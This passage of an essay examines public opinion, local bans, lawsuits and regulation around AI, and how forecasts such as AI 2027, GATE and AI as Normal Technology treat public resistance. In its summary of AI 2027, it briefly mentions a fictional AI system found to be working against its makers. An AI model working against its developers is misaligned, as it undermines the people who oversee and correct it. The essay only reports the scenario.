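They have not. Pew has asked Americans almost every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the results from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*:

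| Year | More concerned, all adults | More excited, all adults | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during ChatGPT's first year. Fewer than a quarter of adults had used it by then, so most of the people who changed their minds were reacting to what they had heard. Since 2023 the share of adults using ChatGPT has more than doubled, but the share who are mainly concerned is the same, so on average use has made people neither more nor less concerned.

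The flat average combines two opposite trends. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Only 8% of the older group are mainly excited, so most of the fall came from people moving to the middle answer. Both changes are too large to be explained by sampling error.

Concern about AI has grown most in the age group with the most experience of chatbots and eased in one where a majority still does not use them, which fits poorly with stage models. In Pew's February survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Using chatbots may make people more worried, but young adults also have the most to lose if entry-level jobs disappear. Separating the two explanations would require interviewing the same people repeatedly.

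Jobs are a large part of it. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and among under-30s from 61% to 73%. Employers have so far reported little to support that fear. But respondents were predicting two decades ahead, and a firm that hires fewer graduates may not attribute that to AI. Employees are also more hopeful about their own workplaces. In the four-country survey, they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while their bosses expected a cut.

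Answers to Pew's other questions show the same gap between personal and general views. Four in ten adults think AI will be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 31% think it will be bad for them. Teenagers show a much wider gap of the same kind when asked about social media. About two-thirds of adults think AI is advancing too fast, and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years before becoming less positive in 2026, while Pew's measure barely moved in that time. The pollsters ask different questions, and Gallup's cover AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it. Both found that attitudes have worsened most among young adults.

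Opposition to AI only affects permission if people trust somebody to act on it. In 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Among Republicans that share fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74%. The White House changed parties between the two surveys, so many of the answers probably reflected views of the government more than views of AI.

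### Opinion in other countries

In 2025 half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a level that only Italy matched among 25 countries, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The figure was 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that the median across all 25 countries was 34% mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited, which leaves about half of people in a typical country feeling both equally or giving no answer.

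Pew repeated the survey in 37 countries in 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that awareness of AI has grown, that concern has also grown in some places, and that concern is most widespread in rich countries. People in rich countries are also more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). Americans were the third most pessimistic about jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

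Income can't be the whole explanation, though, because South Korea is rich and its people were the least worried about AI in the 2025 survey. Enthusiasm is highest in South-East Asia. More than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026), though expecting a profound change is not the same as approving of it. Japanese respondents are among the least likely to agree with statements about either AI's benefits or its risks.

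Gallup published a much more positive result within a week of Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Among adults who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries thought it would improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 thought it would be good for their country.

Gallup's and Pew's findings can both be true because the two pollsters asked different questions. Gallup asked how people felt, and some of its results leave out those who had never heard of AI. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement and to predict what would happen to jobs. A person can enjoy using a chatbot, expect it to make daily life easier and also expect it to put a neighbour out of work.

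Few countries have a yearly survey series as long as America's, so it is harder to say whether opinion abroad has moved in the same direction as use. India shows the clearest change. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI rose more there than in any other country in Stanford's comparison, but India was still among the least concerned countries in Pew's 2025 survey. If India follows the American pattern, its low concern in 2025 would be a poor guide to how concerned it will be in 2030.

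### Data centres

Opponents of AI can picket data centres, whereas opponents of social media had no building to picket. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and companies have agreed to pay for closed nuclear reactors to reopen to supply them. Neighbours object to the noise, the use of water and land, and the prospect of higher electricity bills.

The most quoted figures on local opposition to data centers come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the quarter, to 833 across 49 states.

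Data Center Watch called the increase a structural shift, not a temporary spike. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. The dollar value was about half the first quarter's but still around twice the quarterly average for 2025. State legislatures do much of their work in the first months of the year, which may explain some of the first-quarter spike.

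These totals combine projects that will never be built with projects that will open a few months late. They also count each project at its announced price, and developers announce far more than they build. Data Center Watch sells detailed versions of its reports to people who worry about political risk, so it has no reason to play the risk down.

Some local governments have moved from rejecting individual data centre projects to temporarily stopping all of them. Lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, with sponsors from both parties, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but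 that governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow New York. Cleveland's city council approved a pause on new standalone data centres. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida that now act before any developer has applied.

Local moratoria have stopped very little data-centre construction so far, on the best available estimate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip and data-centre industries, checked the projects one at a time, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports the results. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centres are in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, are likely to be late. The other moratoria came after the developer had its permit, did not cover the site, or will expire before construction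 is due to start. Developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027, so those three projects amount to about 6% of one year's additions. The estimate leaves out a pause by the Texas environmental regulator, which could matter a good deal because Texas is one of the largest markets.

Both counts can be right because Data Center Watch includes every kind of local obstruction, such as a zoning refusal or a lawsuit, while SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoria. A developer who gives up because of a hostile planning board appears only in Data Center Watch's count.

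The history of nuclear power suggests it is too early to dismiss the data centre moratoria. American reactor output kept rising for more than a decade after orders for new reactors collapsed. Data centres take a few years to build, so refusals in 2026 would mostly affect capacity in 2028 and later. However, a developer refused by one county can go to another, which a utility tied to its own customers could not easily do. Developers will lose that option if counties and states willing to host data centres become scarce.

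People who vote for local bans also give up almost nothing. A county that bans data centres can still use chatbots that run on computers hundreds of miles away. Similarly, European countries that refused to plant genetically modified crops still imported them as animal feed. Bans that require so little sacrifice can last a long time, but they don't limit use.

### Schools and children

The first formal bans on using AI did not last. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the ban that May. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* notes that other districts banned AI tools and later changed their minds, while some were still considering bans. School bans were hard to enforce because pupils had AI at home and on their phones. Teachers were using it too.

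Italy's nationwide ban was almost as short. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age question and more information about privacy. The regulator dropped the ban after getting these changes, much as New York's mayor got the wires buried.

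Lawmakers have since concentrated on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. One in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring companion chatbot services to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine every three hours. On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that he thought could amount to a ban for under-18s. That November, Character.AI, which several families had sued after their children came to harm, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. These limits are milder than the age limits on social media accounts adopted by Australia and others, but in both cases the first users to lose access are minors, who cannot vote.

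### A lawsuit and requests from inside the industry

On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

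A court order of that kind would be the largest withdrawal of permission in any of the histories covered here. It would be hard to get, because judges seldom use consumer law to halt an entire line of research, and the companies will probably argue that the decision belongs to legislatures. Delay often helped opponents of nuclear power and modified crops because builders and seed companies needed permits before they could go ahead. AI developers in the United States need no licence to train a model, so they can continue while the case proceeds.

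Some of the pressure for restraint comes from people who build AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

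In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei set out what the law should contain. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a dangerous training run. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

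David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since large firms can absorb the cost of assessments more easily than small ones. There is also a precedent in Edison's request that the authorities ban his rival's alternating current. But that ban would have spared Edison's own system, whereas Amodei's waiting period would apply first to the leading developers, including Anthropic.

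None of these proposals would reduce the use of AI. A 90-day wait between models would be too short to show up on an adoption curve drawn from yearly figures, and people would keep using the models already on sale.

### Reversals and complaints

Few of the developments since 2021 count as reversals in the sense used for the older technologies.

| Development | Measure | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Dip in AI use at large US firms, summer 2025 | Adoption | No, too small and brief |
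| Americans' growing concern since 2021 | Approval | Yes |
| New York's and local pauses on data centres | Permission to build | Yes in those places, if governments renew them |
| School bans and Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | Permission to use | No, lifted within months |
| California's rules for companion chatbots | Permission to use | A small one |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November 2026 | Permission to develop | Complaint until a court acts |
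| Employees' letter and Amodei's proposals, 2026 | Permission to develop | Requests |

The fall in approval is the best-supported change, with concern up 15 points and excitement down by half over five years. Reason's essay warns that Americans may reject AI as a result, just as it argues the antinuclear movement effectively destroyed the nuclear industry in the 1970s. But before most Americans turned against nuclear power, slower growth in electricity demand and rising costs had already cut reactor orders to a handful a year.

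AI use has risen despite local opposition to data centres and public concern about the technology. In the spring of 2026, while local groups were blocking or delaying data centre projects worth $68 billion, the share of American workers whose employers had introduced AI tools rose by six points, twice the previous quarter's gain. The Census Bureau's count of firms using AI rose by about two-fifths between November 2025 and October 2026. Most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, and most of them are now more concerned than excited about AI.

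## What AI forecasts assume about acceptance

Forecasts of AI over the next decade make an assumption, sometimes by omission, about what happens when people use a technology that worries them. Some forecasters draw adoption curves that only rise. Others describe an unhappy public whose protests barely affect events, or assume that caution slows adoption but never reverses it.

### Protest in AI 2027

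The best-known scenario of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. In one of its two endings, a system far better than the best human at every cognitive task exists by December 2027.

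Public opinion comes up often in AI 2027 and is mostly hostile. In late 2026, as people begin to fear for their jobs, 10,000 protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap system that works better than its typical employee. By then, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. The White House knows AI is deeply unpopular, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to a booming stock market, and returns to its race with China.

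Through September 2027, none of this changes what OpenBrain builds or when. According to a footnote, only the executive branch could stop the company, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. OpenBrain also keeps its best systems to itself, so the public is arguing about products that are months out of date. Rival American companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the president already backs it.

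In the scenario, public anger affects events only once. In October 2027, a leak to the press reveals evidence that the newest system is working against its makers, which sets off a much bigger backlash. The White House responds by creating a joint committee of officials and company executives. The two endings differ in whether that committee slows the work down.

In this story, approval therefore falls while permission barely changes. That is plausible over less than three years, but the older histories include faster reversals. Germany's government reversed its nuclear policy within months of the Fukushima accident, and New York's mayor ordered unsafe wires cut down soon after John Feeks died among them. Both decisions came from executives, the kind of official that Kokotajlo and colleagues consider decisive.

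The scenario anticipated the public mood better than the form the opposition took. In early 2026, Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described demonstrations far smaller than the one in the story. Up to 500 people marched past AI companies' offices, and 200 went to Virginia's state capital. That April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that the opposition was starting to turn violent. The most effective opponents went to county planning boards to stop data centres, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world without any local resistance.

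The scenario follows the stage model in its account of everyday use. At first, most people will not let an AI assistant buy things without checking with them. Over the next few years, they come to allow small purchases as the systems prove reliable. This may well be right for shopping, but it relies on the old assumption that people come to accept a technology by using it.

### Curves that only rise

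*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model built for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Anyone can run the model online with their own assumptions. In the model, spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's work. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

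The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on C, the effective compute behind the most capable system:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − log(T / 10^Δ)] / Δ

T is the compute needed to automate all tasks, and f₀ is the share of tasks that AI can already do. Δ is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the point where automation starts to matter and T. If f₀ is zero and Δ is 4, every tenfold increase automates another quarter of all tasks. Compute already used for training stays in the total, so the automated share, f, never falls.

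That rule is sensible for what AI can do, because developers rarely lose a capability once they have it, but poor for what people are allowed to do with AI. GATE makes little distinction between the two, since in the model AI does a task whenever the benefits exceed the costs.

Erdil and colleagues do include several frictions:

- Rapid expansion costs extra. Adding an amount I to a capital stock of K costs I + a × I² / (2K), where a is measured in years. With a stock of 100 and a set at 5, adding 20 in a year costs 30, and adding 100 costs 350.
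- Investors capture only part of the benefit of research, so they may do too little of it.
- Investors are unsure how much compute full automation needs, which makes them cautious.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to other tasks or never work again.

Each friction in the model is technical or economic. A company in a hurry can pay 350 instead of 100 for its data centres, but it cannot pay a county to lift a ban on them. Investors may believe that automation will stall at, say, 60% of tasks, but they are always wrong, because automation in the model always reaches 100%.

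GATE also includes no one who could object. A "social planner" makes every decision, with the aim of maximising the consumption of one representative household. The Luddites smashed machines because cheap cloth benefited most of the country at their expense, and a model with only one household cannot represent that conflict. Even in the setting where displaced workers never find another task, the planner keeps investing, and the model includes no votes, strikes or lawsuits.

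Users can manually add some political constraints, such as a cap on the size of training runs to imitate regulation, or a tax on chips. But the model cannot produce a cap on its own in response to job losses. Erdil and colleagues say future versions might include limits on electricity supply and rules that protect particular occupations, such as lawyers and judges.

McKinsey's research institute made a more conventional projection in *Notes from the AI Frontier* in 2018. It estimated that AI would add about $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and that around 70% of companies would have adopted at least one kind of AI by then. It expected an S-curve, with a slow start while companies paid for the change and a steep rise as competitors followed.

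The Census Bureau's figures so far are consistent with McKinsey's projection and with a much lower one. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the Bureau's counts of firms using AI in November 2025 and October 2026, reaches just over 70% at the end of 2030. A curve with a ceiling of 50% fits the same two points exactly and reaches 47%. The comparison with McKinsey is loose, because its count included older tools such as image recognition. The ceiling is unknown, which is also why forecasts of internet use failed. An S-curve assumes a fixed ceiling, but a legislature might lower it.

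### Speed limits in AI as Normal Technology

The main rival to the fast scenarios is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They argue that AI's economic and social effects will take decades to unfold, as those of earlier technologies did. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They present their view as a description of today's AI, a prediction, and advice about how to treat it.

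Their argument relies on four stages. The table combines the account of them in *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' close reading of the essay, with Narayanan's examples of each stage from *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and models | Large language models | Lessons that come only from real use; knowledge that firms keep secret or never write down |
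| Innovation | Developers turn models into products | An AI code editor | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Safety; the time it takes to build a track record |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalisation | How fast institutions can reorganise |

"AI as Normal Technology" gives a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as one example of a safety limit. The health-software company Epic found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. On adoption, the paper cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers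 had reached just 20% of adults three years after going on sale, but they were expensive, and their owners may have used them for many more hours.

An interview published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, makes the same distinction between capability and use. AI companies determine how fast models improve, but the pace of adoption depends on how quickly people change their behaviour and other companies find new ways to make money.

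Public acceptance matters more here than in GATE or *AI 2027*. Existing law, new regulation, consumers' preferences and companies' fear of lawsuits or a backlash can all slow adoption. Slow adoption also slows invention because researchers need feedback from real use, so if the public refused to use a kind of AI, it would improve more slowly.

The fourth stage, diffusion, is the weak point. Second Thoughts summarises it as changing processes, laws and norms "to support adoption", which fixes the direction of change and leaves only the pace open. In Europe the law on genetically modified crops changed in the opposite direction, and a 2015 reform made it easier for governments to ban planting. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology follows a fixed path, so nothing in their outlook rules out a reversal. But a speed limit on diffusion affects only when adoption happens, and in some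 of the five histories adoption was blocked.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some of the slowness they predict. They want regulators to keep people in control of AI systems, and they expect markets to encourage this too because unreliable AI is bad for business. If governments ignore the advice and the systems become reliable, two of their reasons for expecting slow adoption will no longer hold.

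Brookings' *Putting on the brakes*, from the late 2010s, argues that social norms can slow adoption, whereas the most dramatic forecasts of job losses implicitly assume that firms will adopt labour-saving technology almost at once. Firms must pay to retrain workers and reorganise, and they need customers willing to use the result. Over 70% of American drivers said they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up from about 60% in 2017, after widely reported accidents. Three in five Americans would have been uncomfortable with a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. In Phoenix, people attacked and vandalised the cars of Waymo, Google's self-driving project.

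Self-driving cars have since provided a partial test. Most drivers had said they would refuse to ride in one, but Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities, so fear in surveys was a poor guide to demand. A regulator's response to one accident had a greater effect on Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later.

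A forecast can also include a stall without giving the public any role in it. In the "Plateau" scenario of CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI settles into useful but narrow applications because data runs short and American investment dries up.

| Forecast | Where public acceptance enters | How it treats resistance |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Protests, polls, a backlash after a leak | Describes it, but gives it almost no effect until late 2027 |
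| GATE | Nowhere, unless the user adds a cap or tax | Leaves it out; the share of tasks AI can do never falls |
| McKinsey, 2018 | Nowhere in the curve | Assumes that adoption only rises |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Safety, law, norms, fear of backlash | Models it as a brake |
| Brookings | Consumers' fear and attitudes | Describes it as a brake |
| CFG's "Plateau" | Nowhere in the cause of the stall | Leaves it out; the limits are technical and financial |

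### Readings of history

Most of these forecasters appeal to the past, but they take different lessons from it. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), argues that much of the dispute over AI's future is about how to read history, and that technical expertise cannot settle it. It calls the people who expect AI to transform society soon "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics".

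People have long extended curves to make such predictions. Early in the twentieth century the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal output was doubling and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but he argues that a new and steeper S-curve always replaces it, so progress as a whole accelerates without limit. Theodore Modis, who says he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone else, replies that Kurzweil is looking at the middle of one large S-curve, which will flatten like the others.

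Modis's own record shows that sceptical forecasts can be too low. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% when they wrote, and it has risen since.

They identify three questions that divide the camps: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. For the third, they compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks. All three questions are about what technology can do, and none covers whether the public will permit it, probably because neither camp has emphasized that. Agreeing with Kurzweil or Modis on all three would not help a reader predict whether Germany would close its reactors.

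Sceptics and transformationalists can use the same example, Paul David's account of electric motors in factories, to support opposite forecasts. Sceptics point to the decades of delay, and transformationalists point to the surge that followed. Neither side can learn much from the example about opposition to a new technology, because hardly anyone campaigned against motors.

### Reasons to leave acceptance out

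Forecasters who ignore public acceptance have a serious defence, based on the use of AI inside laboratories, the ease of distributing software, and rivalry between states.

The laboratory argument is the most distinctive to AI. A reactor or a new seed affects the world only when somebody uses it, but an AI system can help build its successor without any outside customers. In the *AI 2027* scenario, about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 officials know the full abilities of a system the public has never used. Leading developers already rely heavily on AI in their own research. If progress comes mainly from inside the laboratories, a drop in public use would hardly slow it.

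Laboratories still depend on the outside world for money, land and electricity. OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centres by late 2025, and investors put up such sums because they expect sales. By August 2027 the main Chinese site in the story draws 4 gigawatts, almost twice the combined capacity of the three closed American nuclear plants that owners are now reopening. Sites that large need grid connections and local permits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves. Redesigning itself doesn't give an AI access to hospital records or the right to run a drug trial.

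The laboratory argument is still strong over short periods. Data centres already in operation would keep running after a wave of local bans, much as American reactor output kept growing after orders collapsed. Someone who expects the decisive advances by the end of 2027 can reasonably ignore a planning dispute over a site due to open in 2029.

People do not have to live near software such as a chatbot, and a developer can offer it to a whole country at once. This is partly why school bans on ChatGPT were short-lived. Anyone who has downloaded a model that runs on their own computer can keep it even if the law forbids it.

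But a government can also cut off an online service overnight, as Italy did with ChatGPT and India with TikTok, which it could not do with tractors. Individuals may get around a ban, but banks, hospitals and law firms mostly obey one, and much of AI's economic value depends on organisations like these. Rules on who may sign a diagnosis or a legal filing could limit AI's use in those jobs without restricting the software itself. Data centres, like nuclear reactors, also need sites where they can face local opposition, though local moratoria have so far delayed few projects.

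Rivalry between states is the hardest of the three to answer. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an interview in which Vice President J. D. Vance, who had read the scenario, said he didn't know whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause as well. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues from the same concern that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. It also objects that an impact that is gradual at first need not stay gradual.

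Earlier technologies are imperfect guides here. Germany gave up nuclear power while neighbouring France kept it, and Europe imported genetically modified soya that it would not grow, but neither risked its security in the way American officials fear the United States would by abstaining from AI. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Most governments that started or considered a weapons programme abandoned it, but many were protected by an ally that kept its own weapons, and the United States has no such ally in AI.

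Even so, rivalry protects research much more than public use. A government could race to build military AI while banning companion chatbots for children or keeping AI out of courtrooms. China, one of the two main competitors, already blocks its citizens from many foreign websites. Rivalry would then support a forecast of rising capability but undermine one of smoothly rising adoption.

The forecasts also create some of the pressure to race. Fisher and Severini argue that if advanced AI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. In *AI 2027*, China has an interest in an arms-control treaty because it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. Officials make that decision, and different officials could decide otherwise.

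### One curve with a chance of freezing

To estimate how much a forecaster can miss by leaving out resistance, we can start with the logistic path from the first worked example, which rises from 10% in year 0 to 91% in year 15.

Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance that a ban, a boycott or a power shortage permanently freezes adoption at its current level. The 3% is illustrative. Nobody has measured the true rate, and Wagenvoort's collection is too skewed towards successes to estimate it from.

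With a 3% chance of a freeze each year, the chance of getting through 15 years without one is 63%. Because more than half of all paths never freeze, the median forecast for year 15 is 91%, the same as it would be with no freeze risk. But 14% of paths freeze within the first five years, at 33% adoption or below, and average adoption across all paths in year 15 is 76%.

A forecast that gives only the median or the single most likely path leaves out less likely events. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their scenario as close to their most likely path, so it was reasonable to leave such an event out, but a reader would be wrong to treat the most likely path as a safe one.

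The assumptions differ between rows of the table. In the third row, each freeze lasts five years and growth then resumes where it stopped. In the fourth, the yearly chance of a freeze is 6% multiplied by the share of people who have adopted, so it starts at 0.6% and passes 5% as adoption nears 90%.

| Chance of a freeze | Paths never frozen by year 15 | Paths below 50% at year 15 | Median | Average |
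|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 91% | 91% |
| 3% a year, permanent | 63% | 19% | 91% | 76% |
| 3% a year, lasting five years | 63% | 2% | 91% | 84% |
| Rises with use, permanent | 64% | 9% | 91% | 82% |
| 10% a year, permanent | 21% | 52% | 48% | 52% |

If freezes end, most of their effect disappears. A path with a single five-year freeze is never below 69% at year 15. The assumption that freezes end fits cases such as the American stall in electric service during the Depression, but it fits Sweden's reactors poorly, since their use did not recover after the government reversed its policy.

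If the risk rises with use, about the same share of paths freeze in the end, but later and at higher levels of adoption. Only 5% freeze in the first five years. Iran's blackout and most of the restrictions on social media fit this pattern, since they came after use was widespread. Late setbacks look mild in the table only because a freeze preserves the adoption already reached. A ban that halved use would lower adoption by 5 percentage points if it were at 10%, and by 45 points if it were at 90%.

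A small annual risk of a permanent freeze barely changes the median forecast, but a larger one lowers it sharply. The median is still 88% when the risk is 5% a year, but drops to 48% at 10%. Forecasters who disagree mildly about politics could therefore publish nearly identical central forecasts, while a somewhat larger disagreement would nearly halve the median.

The length of the forecast matters as much as the rate. An event with a 3% yearly chance occurs in 9% of paths over three years, roughly the span of *AI 2027*, and in 37% over 15 years. GATE's users and McKinsey's clients were planning over periods closer to 15 years.
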